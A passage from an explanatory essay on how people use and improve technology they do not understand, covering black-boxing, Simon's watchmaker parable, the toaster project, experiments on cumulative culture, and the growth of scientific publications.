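A single smooth curve would also fit poorly with the idea that culture made change faster. If the pace of milestones followed one formula before and after people began to learn from one another, culture only continued an acceleration that was already under way. Perreault's comparison of artefacts with animals is better evidence about culture's effect, because he didn't have to decide which changes were important.

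## How can people use knowledge that they do not understand?

No one can now learn more than a tiny part of what people collectively know. As Popper argued, knowledge can exist outside anyone's head, but knowledge in a book has no practical effect by itself. People can benefit from knowledge they never learned mostly because someone else has built it into a device, a procedure or a piece of advice.

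The heating wire in a toaster has to glow red in air thousands of times without burning through. In 1905 the American metallurgist Albert Marsh found an alloy of nickel and chromium that could do this. Once manufacturers could make the alloy reliably, they sold it as wire of known thickness and resistance. An engineer designing a toaster needed only those figures to work out how much wire to use, and didn't have to know that a thin layer of chromium oxide protects the metal from the air. Marsh didn't have to know this either, since people can improve things without understanding them. The engineer then put the wire behind a lever and a dial, and the person making breakfast only has to learn how to use those.

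People can use knowledge they do not understand through black-boxing, which means packaging a device or result so that people can use it by its inputs and outputs without knowing how it works. Somebody first gets the thing to work the same way every time, then hides its workings behind a few controls, and other people use it as a part in what they build. Hudson's *Black boxing* quotes *Pandora's Hope* (1999), in which the French sociologist Bruno Latour defined black-boxing as the way success makes scientific and technical work invisible. He called it a paradox that "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become".

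Latour included settled facts as well as machines. In 1952 several laboratories were still competing to find the shape of the DNA molecule. Thirty years later a biologist could write a program to compare DNA sequences without thinking about the double helix or the design of the computer that ran the program.

People can also follow a procedure without understanding it. A child doing long division has to know which digit to bring down next, but not why the method works. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to perform a larger number of important operations "without thinking about them". He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments. Before Europeans had Arabic numerals, dividing one large number by another took a good mathematician, and Whitehead thought an ancient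 Greek would be astonished to learn that much of Western Europe could now do it. He even suspected that the people who first wrote 0 to mark an empty column had no clear idea of zero as a number.

### Two watchmakers

Packaging also lets people build complicated things much faster. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity*, with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora joins ten parts into a small subassembly that holds together, then ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but when the phone rings he loses only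 his work on the current assembly.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus gets through all 1,000 parts without a call about 43 times in a million attempts, since $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.000043$. Hora completes an assembly without a call 90% of the time.

To compare their work, let $S_k$ be the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of $k$ pieces, and $p$ the chance of a call at each step. Before adding the last piece, the watchmaker must put the other $k-1$ together, which takes $S_{k-1}$ steps on average. Adding the last piece takes one more step. A call at that point sends him back to the beginning, so on average he has to do all this $1/(1-p)$ times:

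$$S_k = \frac{S_{k-1}+1}{1-p}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad S_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

For Tempus, $k$ is the number of parts in the watch. For Hora, $k$ is always ten, and the result has to be multiplied by the number of assemblies.

| Parts in the watch | Chance of a call at each step | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 173 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
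| 1,000 | 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |
| 10,000 | 1% | $4 \times 10^{45}$ | 11,746 |

If a watch has ten times as many parts, Hora takes ten times as long to build it, and Tempus will never finish it. But subassemblies help much less when a watchmaker can expect only about one call per watch, as in the first two rows.

Simon himself put Hora's advantage at about 4,000 to one, although his own numbers give 1,973. The computer scientist Jerome Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computing course at MIT, traced the mistake. Simon worked out that a call costs Tempus 100 steps on average and Hora only five, and multiplied by the ratio of 20. But most of Hora's attempts run to the end and take the full ten steps, so his average attempt takes about nine and a half steps, and the ratio should have been about ten. Saltzer suspects that the journal's reviewers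 knew little about probability and trusted Simon to get that part right. Readers can use the parable without doing the arithmetic, so they had little reason to check it either. A mistake in a black box can last a long time for this reason. This one did no harm, because Hora wins easily with either figure. (An earlier version of the correction also contained a slip.)

Simon meant the parable to cover organisms as well as artefacts. Parts that come together by chance usually drift apart unless they first form a stable arrangement. Stable arrangements last long enough to become parts of something larger, so nobody has to plan the stages. He concluded that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". He also applied the idea to empires, noting that Alexander the Great's broke up after his death into some of the large states he had joined together.

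Modularity is therefore common to biological and cultural evolution, but Simon's parable fits some biological events better than others. It fits the origin of plastids, when one working cell began living inside another. Ordinary selection is a weaker match. When a harmful mutation kills its carrier, the rest of the population still has a complete working design, so nothing falls back into loose parts. Simon admitted that his assumptions were unrealistic, but he thought they understated the advantage of hierarchy. His argument also applies to crystals, which do not evolve by natural selection, so shared modularity is poor evidence that life and knowledge evolve by the same process.

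He also explained why a few controls are often enough. In a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles, temperature differences within a room would even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms would take days. After the first few hours, we would need only one thermometer per room. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, because what happens inside each part depends only weakly on the details of the others. The toaster's designer can likewise use the wire's resistance and ignore its atoms.

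A system is much harder to divide well when its parts all affect one another strongly. Saltzer gives the weather as an example, and adds that even when a good division exists, designers may have to find it among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

### A toaster from raw materials

Modules also let people divide the work, since someone can make one of Hora's subassemblies without seeing a watch. Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, found out how far this division had gone when he tried to make an electric toaster on his own, starting with ore and oil.

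Thwaites first took apart the cheapest toaster he could find. It cost £3.94 and had 404 parts, according to The Marginalian (2011). Gizmodo's *$5 Homemade Toaster Teaches the Value of Walmart* reports that the toaster contained about 100 materials, which he cut to five: iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic.

Thwaites nearly failed to make even the iron. In *Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box*, the Yale psychologist Frank Keil recounts that Thwaites had to ask experts where to look for ore, and that at the mine he didn't know where to dig. His pickaxe was useless, but a veteran miner took pity on him and gave him 40 kilograms of good ore. In an account that Marketplace (2009) quotes, Thwaites says he first tried a fifteenth-century smelting method, using a chimney pot, some hair-dryers and a leaf blower, but the iron wasn't pure enough. He then found a 2001 patent on industrial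 smelting, and eventually made usable iron in a microwave oven. His attempt to make plastic from raw materials failed.

Thomas Thwaites's attempt to build a toaster himself took nine months and cost £1,187.54 (Dezeen, *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*), about 300 times the price of the toaster he was copying. The finished toaster ran for about five seconds. Econlib (2013) objects to calling this a success, and points out that Thwaites also bought many of his materials and travelled on trains that other people had built. This strengthens the case that people rely on knowledge they do not understand, because even a man determined to do everything himself could not get far without other people's black boxes, and a microwave is far more complicated than a toaster.

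Thwaites was also much better placed than the imaginary person who tries to make a pencil with no inherited knowledge, because he could consult books, a patent and a metallurgist. In Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering*, he said he had expected smelting to be easy because "we" have done it for thousands of years, and then realised that he was no cleverer than his ancestors. He could learn what to do from books, but he lacked the practice of someone who smelts iron for a living. He thought a few more tries with the old method would probably have worked. He may well be right, but he would still have been a beginner at smelting iron, and he would have had 99 other materials left to make.

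### More than one head can hold

Thwaites ran into a limit that the physicist César Hidalgo calls the "personbyte". According to Physics World, this is the total amount of information that one person can hold. If making something takes more knowledge than that, several people have to share it, and if it takes more than one company can hold (a "firmbyte"), several companies do. A summary of Hidalgo's ideas by tutor2u gives the example of toothpaste, which nearly everybody can use but very few people could make.

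A personbyte seems hard to measure, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact size. If anything, the argument understates the number of people needed. Three people cannot hold three personbytes of separate knowledge, because each must also learn enough about the others' work to fit in with it. Hidalgo, in *Why Information Grows*, compares people forming teams and firms to cells forming multicellular organisms. The comparison works for the division of labour, but firms do not reproduce as organisms do, the same problem as with treating societies as new individuals.

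If a team holds the knowledge, moving it means moving the team. In the Thought Economics interview *César Hidalgo on The Laws of Knowledge*, Hidalgo describes how the industrialist John Hughes founded an ironworks in the nineteenth century in what is now Donetsk, Ukraine. The ironworks made pig iron, one of the simplest forms of iron, yet Hughes had to bring seven ships carrying equipment and more than 100 people. Hidalgo also mentions Samuel Slater, who took English mill technology to the United States. Slater's associate Moses Brown profited from the mill but couldn't have built another elsewhere, whereas the apprentices who had worked there could.

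These are selected stories, and some knowledge, such as a recipe or a computer program, travels very well without people. But the stories show an important difference between having a device and being able to make it. A toaster shipped to a country where nobody knows how to make wire will work there until it breaks.

People can keep using something after the ability to make it has gone, so the loss is easy to miss. Hidalgo estimates that unused knowledge decays by 3–6% a month, or "nearly 50% a year". Compounded, his monthly rates come to 31–52% a year, so his yearly figure is near the top of the range. He thinks that a country that stops building underground railways for 20 years is back at the start of the learning curve, even though passengers still ride the old lines every day. Builders at the Ise shrine in Japan avoid this problem by rebuilding it every 20 years, with those who worked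 on it last time training the next generation.

Rebuilding would be much harder if the experts disappeared all at once. Keil discusses a book by the science writer Lewis Dartnell about how survivors might restart technology after a disaster that killed 99 people in 100. They could live on leftover goods for a while, but everything would wear out within a few generations. The survivors would have some advantages over Thwaites, since they could train specialists and would vaguely remember what was possible. Even so, they might starve before they could make metal, because high-yielding grain is the product of thousands of years of selection by farmers.

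### Is it rational to rely on experts?

People can test a toaster by using it, but much of what they take from others is advice or information, which is harder to check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these but not all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

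Hardwig argues that such beliefs can be rational anyway. Suppose a researcher has good evidence that a drug called laetrile doesn't cure cancer, and a patient has good reason to think that the researcher has done the necessary work. Then the patient has good reason to believe it too, even if the patient couldn't follow the studies. If we deny this, Hardwig says, we have to accept that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become.

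Hardwig argues that someone who thought for themselves on every subject, instead of relying on experts, would end up with crude, untested opinions and be less rational as a result. He even says that people who recognise someone as an expert can't rationally reject that person's view on the subject unless they have grounds to suspect bias or dishonesty.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which reports how often a beam of light produced a certain kind of short-lived particle. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events they wanted, and one group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at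 a particular number in the article. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know the result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. The second answer is close to Hidalgo's view that knowledge belongs to networks.

Hardwig concedes that people can spot only the more obvious quacks and may have to suspend judgement when the best experts disagree. He suggests that fraud horrifies scientists partly because it reminds them how much of their own work depends on results they haven't checked.

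More recent work on expertise has moved away from one part of his argument, the claim that the patient's reasons for trusting the researcher are evidence only about the researcher and not about laetrile. It has done so because the claim relies on an unnecessarily narrow idea of evidence. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever even for a parent who does not know how the thermometer works, and a reliable expert's word can be evidence in the same way.

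The harder problem is telling who is reliable. Anybody can check whether an eclipse happens when astronomers said it would, without knowing how they calculated it. But patients can't check a claim about a cancer drug by taking it, because one recovery or one death proves very little. Trusting a device is therefore usually safer than trusting a statement, though a device can also have a fault that takes years to appear.

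### Do users know how little they know?

Hardwig's rational layman knows when to defer, but people often think they understand more than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

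People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, again found this illusion for devices in three studies with 607 people. Power made little difference to how prone people were to it.

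Black-boxing may be part of the cause. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce the result. Everyday English encourages the confusion because "How does this work?" can refer to either. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work.

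*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood quite different things. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they felt less sure that they knew how snow forms. The usual explanation for the drop in ratings is that people discover particular gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something, but they can't have discovered a gap in their knowledge of snow by thinking about zips. They may have become more cautious, which would be sensible, since someone who was wrong about zips may well be wrong about snow. Either way, the size of the drop is a doubtful measure of how little people know about any particular device.

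According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, scientists can also have the illusion of understanding, perhaps partly because people feel they know whatever they can easily look up with a search engine or ask an AI. The essay predicts that the illusion will grow as such answers become easier to get. This is plausible, but it is only a prediction.

### Children and sealed devices

Keil (2026), in *The Disappearance of Insight*, is more worried about children. They start looking for hidden causes well before they go to school, and he thinks they used to learn a great deal by taking things apart. A child could remove a valve or a resistor from an early radio and see what stopped working. This teaches causal understanding, the ability to predict what changing one part of a system will do. A child can't remove parts from a chip with billions of transistors in the same way, so children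 increasingly learn only what a device is for and how to operate it. Their parents often can't help, because the devices are new to them too.

In the article adapted from the book, Keil also argues that devices can change how people think about other things. Clocks, for example, helped Descartes see the human body as a machine. If Keil is right, sealed devices probably make some difference to how children think about causes, but he leaves open whether the effects will be negative, positive or largely inconsequential.

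It is easier to show that devices have become harder to repair than that children now reason less well about causes. Someone who could once have replaced a valve may now have to replace the whole device. But children have also gained new ways to learn. A child who writes a short program can change one line and immediately see what happens, and Whitehead would have expected attention saved on one problem to be available for another. Keil's article does not compare children's causal reasoning before and after devices became opaque, and without that comparison one cannot tell whether the gains make up for the loss.

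## Can technology improve when its makers do not understand it?

Albert Marsh could improve the toaster's heating wire by noticing that his alloy lasted, without understanding why. If most technology improves this way, culture is more like natural selection than people usually assume when they picture an inventor, because natural selection also preserves what works without anyone understanding why.

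There are two main accounts of how people came to make tools good enough to live almost anywhere. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, people reason about cause and effect far better than other animals and use this ability to invent tools for new problems, often within one lifetime. In *What makes us smart*, Henrich (2023) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's version, in which somebody "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and invents something.

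Henrich, Boyd and Richerson defend the cultural niche hypothesis instead. They think a good bow has too many interacting features for any one person to work out. Many people make small changes they often understand poorly, others copy the changes that work, and the improvements add up. On this view, fairly weak intelligence applied by many people over many generations can outdo any genius. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that even paper clips and dinner forks came after a series of worse designs.

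Both sides accept that people reason and that they copy. They disagree about whether tools get better because their makers understand them better. One test is to measure the tools and the makers' understanding over several generations and see whether they improve together.

### A wheel with four weights

Derex, Boyd, Mesoudi and the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon did this in 2019 with students in Lille. The students had to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were $12^4 = 20{,}736$ possible wheels. The students worked in chains of five, with five trials each. Everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did, which gave them a reason to leave good wheels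 behind.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to set spinning. Moving the top and downhill weights outwards shifts the centre of mass towards them, which helps the wheel to start. But this also raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

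In 14 chains, the average speed on the last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. The maximum was about 154, so the fifth generation had closed more than 70% of the gap left by the first. After their trials, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. They averaged 4.6 correct predictions in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth. "They had no clue about why it works," Derex told the magazine.

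That goes a little too far. The students had three possible answers (one wheel was faster, the other was, or there was no difference), so random guessing would average only 3.3. They also avoided many of the worst wheels, usually placing the centre of mass either in the middle or towards the top and downhill side, where it helps. Morin, who was not involved, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random".

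The averages also make the finding that understanding stayed the same look more precise than it is. The researchers' 95% interval for the change in score per generation ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, so scores could have risen by a whole point over the four steps from the first generation to the fifth. The experiment is good evidence that wheels can get much faster without a large gain in understanding, but weaker evidence that there was no gain at all.

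It isn't very surprising that technology can improve without its makers understanding it. A chain had 25 trials in total, and someone who picked 25 wheels at random and kept the fastest would on average end up with one in the top 4%. Keeping a record of what worked can therefore produce some improvement without any insight.

The students improved the wheels without understanding them, but they did so through guided variation rather than natural selection. Every student had exactly one successor, however fast or slow the wheels were, so good designs could not spread from one chain to another. All the improvement came from students trying to make the wheels they inherited faster. Any selection took place among one student's own trials, much as in Campbell's theory of creative thought.

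### Inheriting a theory

In another 14 chains, the students also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding again changed little, though students at the end of these chains did slightly better on the test than those who had inherited no theory.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 read something correct only about inertia, 17 only about the centre of mass, and six about both. The other 18 inherited irrelevant ideas.

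A partly correct theory narrowed what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They then answered questions about inertia better than students without a theory, but did worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass built lopsided wheels and had the opposite strengths.

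The theory may have made students overlook evidence in front of them, or it may have kept them from producing the evidence. To find out which, the researchers looked at students who had inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels. These students also understood inertia better than the centre of mass. So the theories probably did harm by limiting which wheels students tried.

In this task, the gain on one property made up for the loss on the other, but knowing more about one feature of a bow would hardly make up for neglecting all the rest. Derex told Scientific American that people "get stuck with a partially correct solution", so teaching may sometimes hold back invention. That worry is reasonable for untested theories. But each student saw only one theory and could not compare it with rivals, as scientists do. Six people are also too few to show how much a good theory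 helps.

### The same wheel in Lyon and Gothenburg

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. They explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was never the right answer in Lille. Students who assumed that each of the three answers was correct equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points regardless of what they knew.

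The Lyon team built a copy of the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They wrote two longer tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their results, published in 2021, both understanding and speed rose over the generations.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third team's repeat of the experiment, in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. People in every chain passed on theories. In some chains, the experimenter also asked people to explain their reasoning as they worked, and in others people passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made much difference.

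| | Lille | Lyon | Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed, in metres per hour | 154 | 230 | 210 |
| Pay for faster wheels | Yes | No | No |
| Test | 10 pairs, with "no difference" | Two tests of 24 questions, without it | The 10 pairs from Lille, without it |
| Wheel speed | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Test scores | Flat | Rose | Rose slightly |

The "no difference" option probably doesn't explain the disagreement between Lille and Lyon. Suppose a student chooses it for a third of the questions and gets 60% of the others right, for a score of 4 out of 10. If the student learns enough to get 75% of the others right, the score rises to 5. Without the option, it would have risen from 6 to 7.5. So the option would shrink a real improvement by a third, but not hide it. In Gothenburg, where people answered the same ten questions without the option, scores rose only slightly and had no clear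 relation to speed. The longer tests in Lyon may have mattered more, since ten questions give only a rough measure of what somebody knows. The faster wheel may also have made the effects of moving the weights easier to notice.

Högberg and colleagues criticise the test for a different reason, arguing that participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. Högberg's team therefore also scored the participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The scores rose by about 0.4 points per generation up to the fourth, then fell in the fifth, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. People with better theories also built faster wheels.

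This is weak evidence that understanding made the wheels faster. Theories and wheels both improved from one generation to the next, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Later participants could copy sentences from the theory they had inherited, or describe the fast wheels they had been given. The comparison test also measures causal understanding more directly than an essay does, because participants have to make predictions.

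The Lyon result similarly leaves open whether understanding led people to better wheels. Högberg and colleagues report that people in Lyon who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything also came to understand it better, while those who never used it understood it less well. Building wheels may therefore have taught people how wheels work. One test would be to give some chains a correct explanation at the start and see whether their wheels improve faster.

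### What counts as understanding?

The two sides have since moved closer. Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud had argued that technology accumulates because of technical reasoning, the ability to reason, often without words, about the physical properties of objects. In *The elephant in the China shop* (2020), a reply to their critics, they deny that technical reasoning makes people technically omniscient or social learning unimportant. Derex's team accepts that intelligence plays some role.

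Osiurak later argued, with Claidière and Giovanni Federico, that cumulative improvements in tool use depend on causal understanding. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, admires much of their case but calls the term "causal understanding" "slippery". The three first equate causal understanding with technical reasoning, then later treat technical reasoning as just one kind of causal reasoning.

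They also need to distinguish technical reasoning from associative learning, in which an animal or a person learns only that one observable event tends to follow another. They say that technical reasoning involves things one cannot observe, such as forces. But a student who has noticed that wheels with their weights near the middle go fast can answer the questions about inertia correctly without knowing why they do. Higher test scores would then show that students can predict better, which is useful, but not that they reason about forces.

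Heyes also finds it unclear whether technical reasoning is ordinary reasoning applied to tools or a special way of thinking that evolved along with them. Osiurak and colleagues point to a brain network that is active during technical reasoning, but Heyes replies that specialised brain activity can accompany quite general ways of thinking. Even if technical reasoning is special, people might learn it from their culture, as they learn to read. Children in Vanuatu copy the pointless steps in a procedure more faithfully than American children do, so we can't assume that Western students handle tools as people did in the Stone Age.

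Heyes is just as critical of the other side, which defines copying by its result (one person's behaviour comes to match another's) and mostly ignores what happens in the copier's mind. In the wheel experiments, neither side could observe what a student was thinking when a weight moved.

### Do bow-makers understand their bows?

The students had at most about half an hour with an unfamiliar wheel. The Hadza, who live in northern Tanzania, grow up with bows. Boys start making them as young as three, over 95% of men own one, and bows provide most of the meat they eat. If long practice gives people a full understanding of a technology, the Hadza should fully understand their bows.

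The anthropologists Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers between the ages of 15 and 77. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* describes the questions. The bow-makers had to predict how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. For example, would the arrow fly faster, slower or the same if the bow were harder to pull, or if the string sat further from the wood? (A harder pull makes it faster. A string further from the wood makes it slower, because it pushes the arrow over a shorter distance.)

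Harris, Boyd and Wood reported in 2021 that the bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs in a bow's design but not others. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert on how bows work. Some features seemed to follow custom rather than improve performance. Yet the bows can kill many kinds of prey in very different places.

So people can make an excellent bow, and teach others to make one, with only partial causal understanding. It is harder to say whether people first developed the bow this way, because the researchers interviewed people who had inherited a working design. Earlier makers may have understood the reason for a feature, which their descendants then forgot, as can happen with black-boxing. Bow-makers may also know things by feel that are hard to explain in an interview. Harris concluded that the two hypotheses need not exclude each other,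 since causal knowledge seemed to matter for some parts of the technology.

### Why wait two days for bread?

Henrich's best-known example of a technique nobody understands is the processing of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root. Bitter varieties grow well in poor soil, partly because they contain compounds that release cyanide and keep insects away. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Henrich says this work takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day, in extracts reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*

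Boiling alone would remove cassava's bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave too much of the poison. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling whole roots or pieces usually leaves at least half the cyanide, probably because heat disables the enzymes that would break down the compounds containing it. Although the food tastes fine, eating it for years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis.

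Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides that all this work is meant to remove the bitterness, finds a quicker way to do it, and has more time for her children. Years later her family falls ill, and nobody connects the illness with the bread. He calls such steps causally opaque, meaning people can't easily work out what they are for. In his view, natural selection favoured people who trusted inherited practices over their own judgement, because those who tried to improve on them often did worse.

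Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans need much faith. The early steps are hard work but have obvious effects, since they remove the bitterness and prevent acute poisoning. Acute poisoning is easy to notice. *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* describes a Ugandan outbreak in which people fell ill a few hours after eating. The last step has no obvious effect on health, but it is mostly waiting.

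Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich had used, whether the wait changed the taste. Dufour told them that the dough ferments, which makes the bread taste more like sourdough and improves its texture, and that people often remark on how well a woman makes bread. The Tukanoans may therefore wait two days for the same reason that other people leave dough to rise.

But Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans might have acquired the taste because they already made bread this way. They suggest letting people from several cultures try both kinds. If nearly everyone preferred the fermented bread, we would no longer need blind faith to explain the wait.

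Their objection is good, but it counts against only half of Henrich's account, the claim that people need to copy pointless-looking steps on trust. A cook who waits for better bread still doesn't know that waiting removes cyanide. The technique would protect people's health without anybody understanding how, even if they had a good reason of their own for each step. Neither side has a record of how the technique developed, so we don't know whether earlier cooks found the last step through taste, luck or the better health of families who used it.

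Understanding becomes more useful when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes a hypothetical case in which people put hawk feathers on their arrows because hawks fly fast. Then someone realises that the feathers work because they form a spiral around the shaft. Turkey feathers are easier to get and work even better when twisted into the same shape, but someone who knew only to use hawk feathers would have had little reason to try them.

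### Better wheels and new phenomena

The turkey feathers are a better way to get the same spin. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes such improvements from ones that bring a new natural phenomenon into use. A spear-thrower and a bow both use leverage, but a bow also uses the ability of bent wood to store energy, so people would not get a bow just by refining the spear-thrower.

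Derex calls the refinement of known phenomena Type I cumulative culture and the use of additional ones Type II. Type I eventually reaches a limit. Chimpanzees sharpen sticks for hunting with their teeth, but biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which limits how sharp the point can get. Cutting the wood with a stone flake would raise that limit, and hardening the point in a fire would raise it again. Early bicycles had no pedals, so riders pushed them along with their feet. Pedals fixed to the front wheel made bicycles faster, and makers then enlarged that wheel until it became dangerous. The chain drive removed the need for a large wheel.

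The wheel in Lille is a pure case of Type I. A lucky beginner could have built the best of the 20,736 possible wheels on the first try. Even homing pigeons can make this kind of progress. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, pigeons flew home in pairs, and the researchers regularly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. The routes became more direct over these "generations", until there was little left to improve.

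Violins may have improved in a similar way. Over several centuries, the sound holes of the violin and its ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which doubled the power of the sound from the air inside. Over the next two centuries, the holes grew about 30% longer, which added roughly another 60%. Derex reports that the pace is consistent with makers making small copying errors and keeping the designs of the louder instruments, although they may also have experimented deliberately.

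New phenomena can also come into use by accident. An animal that cracks nuts with a stone may knock off a sharp flake, and somebody who sits near a fire may notice that a burnt stick has become harder. These discoveries are useful immediately, so people or animals can learn them without much reasoning. But many phenomena are useless on their own. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, and Derex notes that electricity remained a curiosity until 1600. To use such a phenomenon, somebody has to see a possible purpose for it, combine it with other things, and do work that may never produce anything useful. Derex thinks this probably requires causal reasoning and the ability to pursue distant goals. This argument is theoretical, since the experiments on wheels, paper aeroplanes and spaghetti towers all limited people to a fixed set of phenomena.

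Modern science depends heavily on Type II, but the amount of understanding it needs varies. Doctors were using X-rays to look at broken bones within months of their discovery in 1895. They could predict what X-rays would do, although physicists did not establish that X-rays were waves until 1912. The laser needed much more theory. It relies on a way of producing light that Albert Einstein described in 1917, and nobody built one until 1960. A lamp-maker would have had little chance of arriving at it through small improvements, because a laser with too little power or badly aligned mirrors produces no laser beam to improve on.

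Living things also exploit natural phenomena. A carnivore's teeth use the cutting power of hard edges, and down feathers keep a bird warm by trapping air. But natural selection can't favour a feature for a use it will have in a million years, and a gene that does nothing for its carriers usually decays as mutations build up. People, by contrast, kept rubbing amber for two thousand years because they found it interesting.

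## What could slow the growth of knowledge?

The growth of knowledge could slow or even stop if each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People could study amber without any training, but someone who wants to improve a laser has to learn a lot of physics first. Counts of scientific publications show no sign of a slowdown so far.

The historian Derek de Solla Price began the systematic counting of scientific literature. In his first paper on it, *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, he found that the literature of physics doubled every ten or eleven years. The literature of a narrower field, the theory of determinants and matrices, also grew exponentially at first, but then settled to a steady number of new papers a year. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Price wrote that science had grown by a factor of about 100,000 in three centuries,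 and that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. He was sure this growth couldn't last, because another factor of 100 would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", as quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*. He expected science to follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

Mathematics grew more slowly than physics. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, fits a curve to Kenneth May's count of mathematical abstracts from 1868 to 1965. The curve rises by 2.5% a year, which gives a doubling time of $\ln 2 / 0.025$, or about 28 years.

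*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases, one of which covers publications back to the seventeenth century. Across science as a whole, the number of publications grew by an average of 4.10% a year, which doubles it every 17.3 years, but the pace varied.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
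| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

A single exponential curve fitted the totals better than a single logistic one, so Price's levelling-off had not shown up by 2018. But it would show up only slowly in the totals, because each total includes everything published up to that year. At 5.08% growth, the newest year accounts for just under 5% of the total. If yearly output had stopped growing, the total would still have risen by 68% over the next 14 years, instead of doubling.

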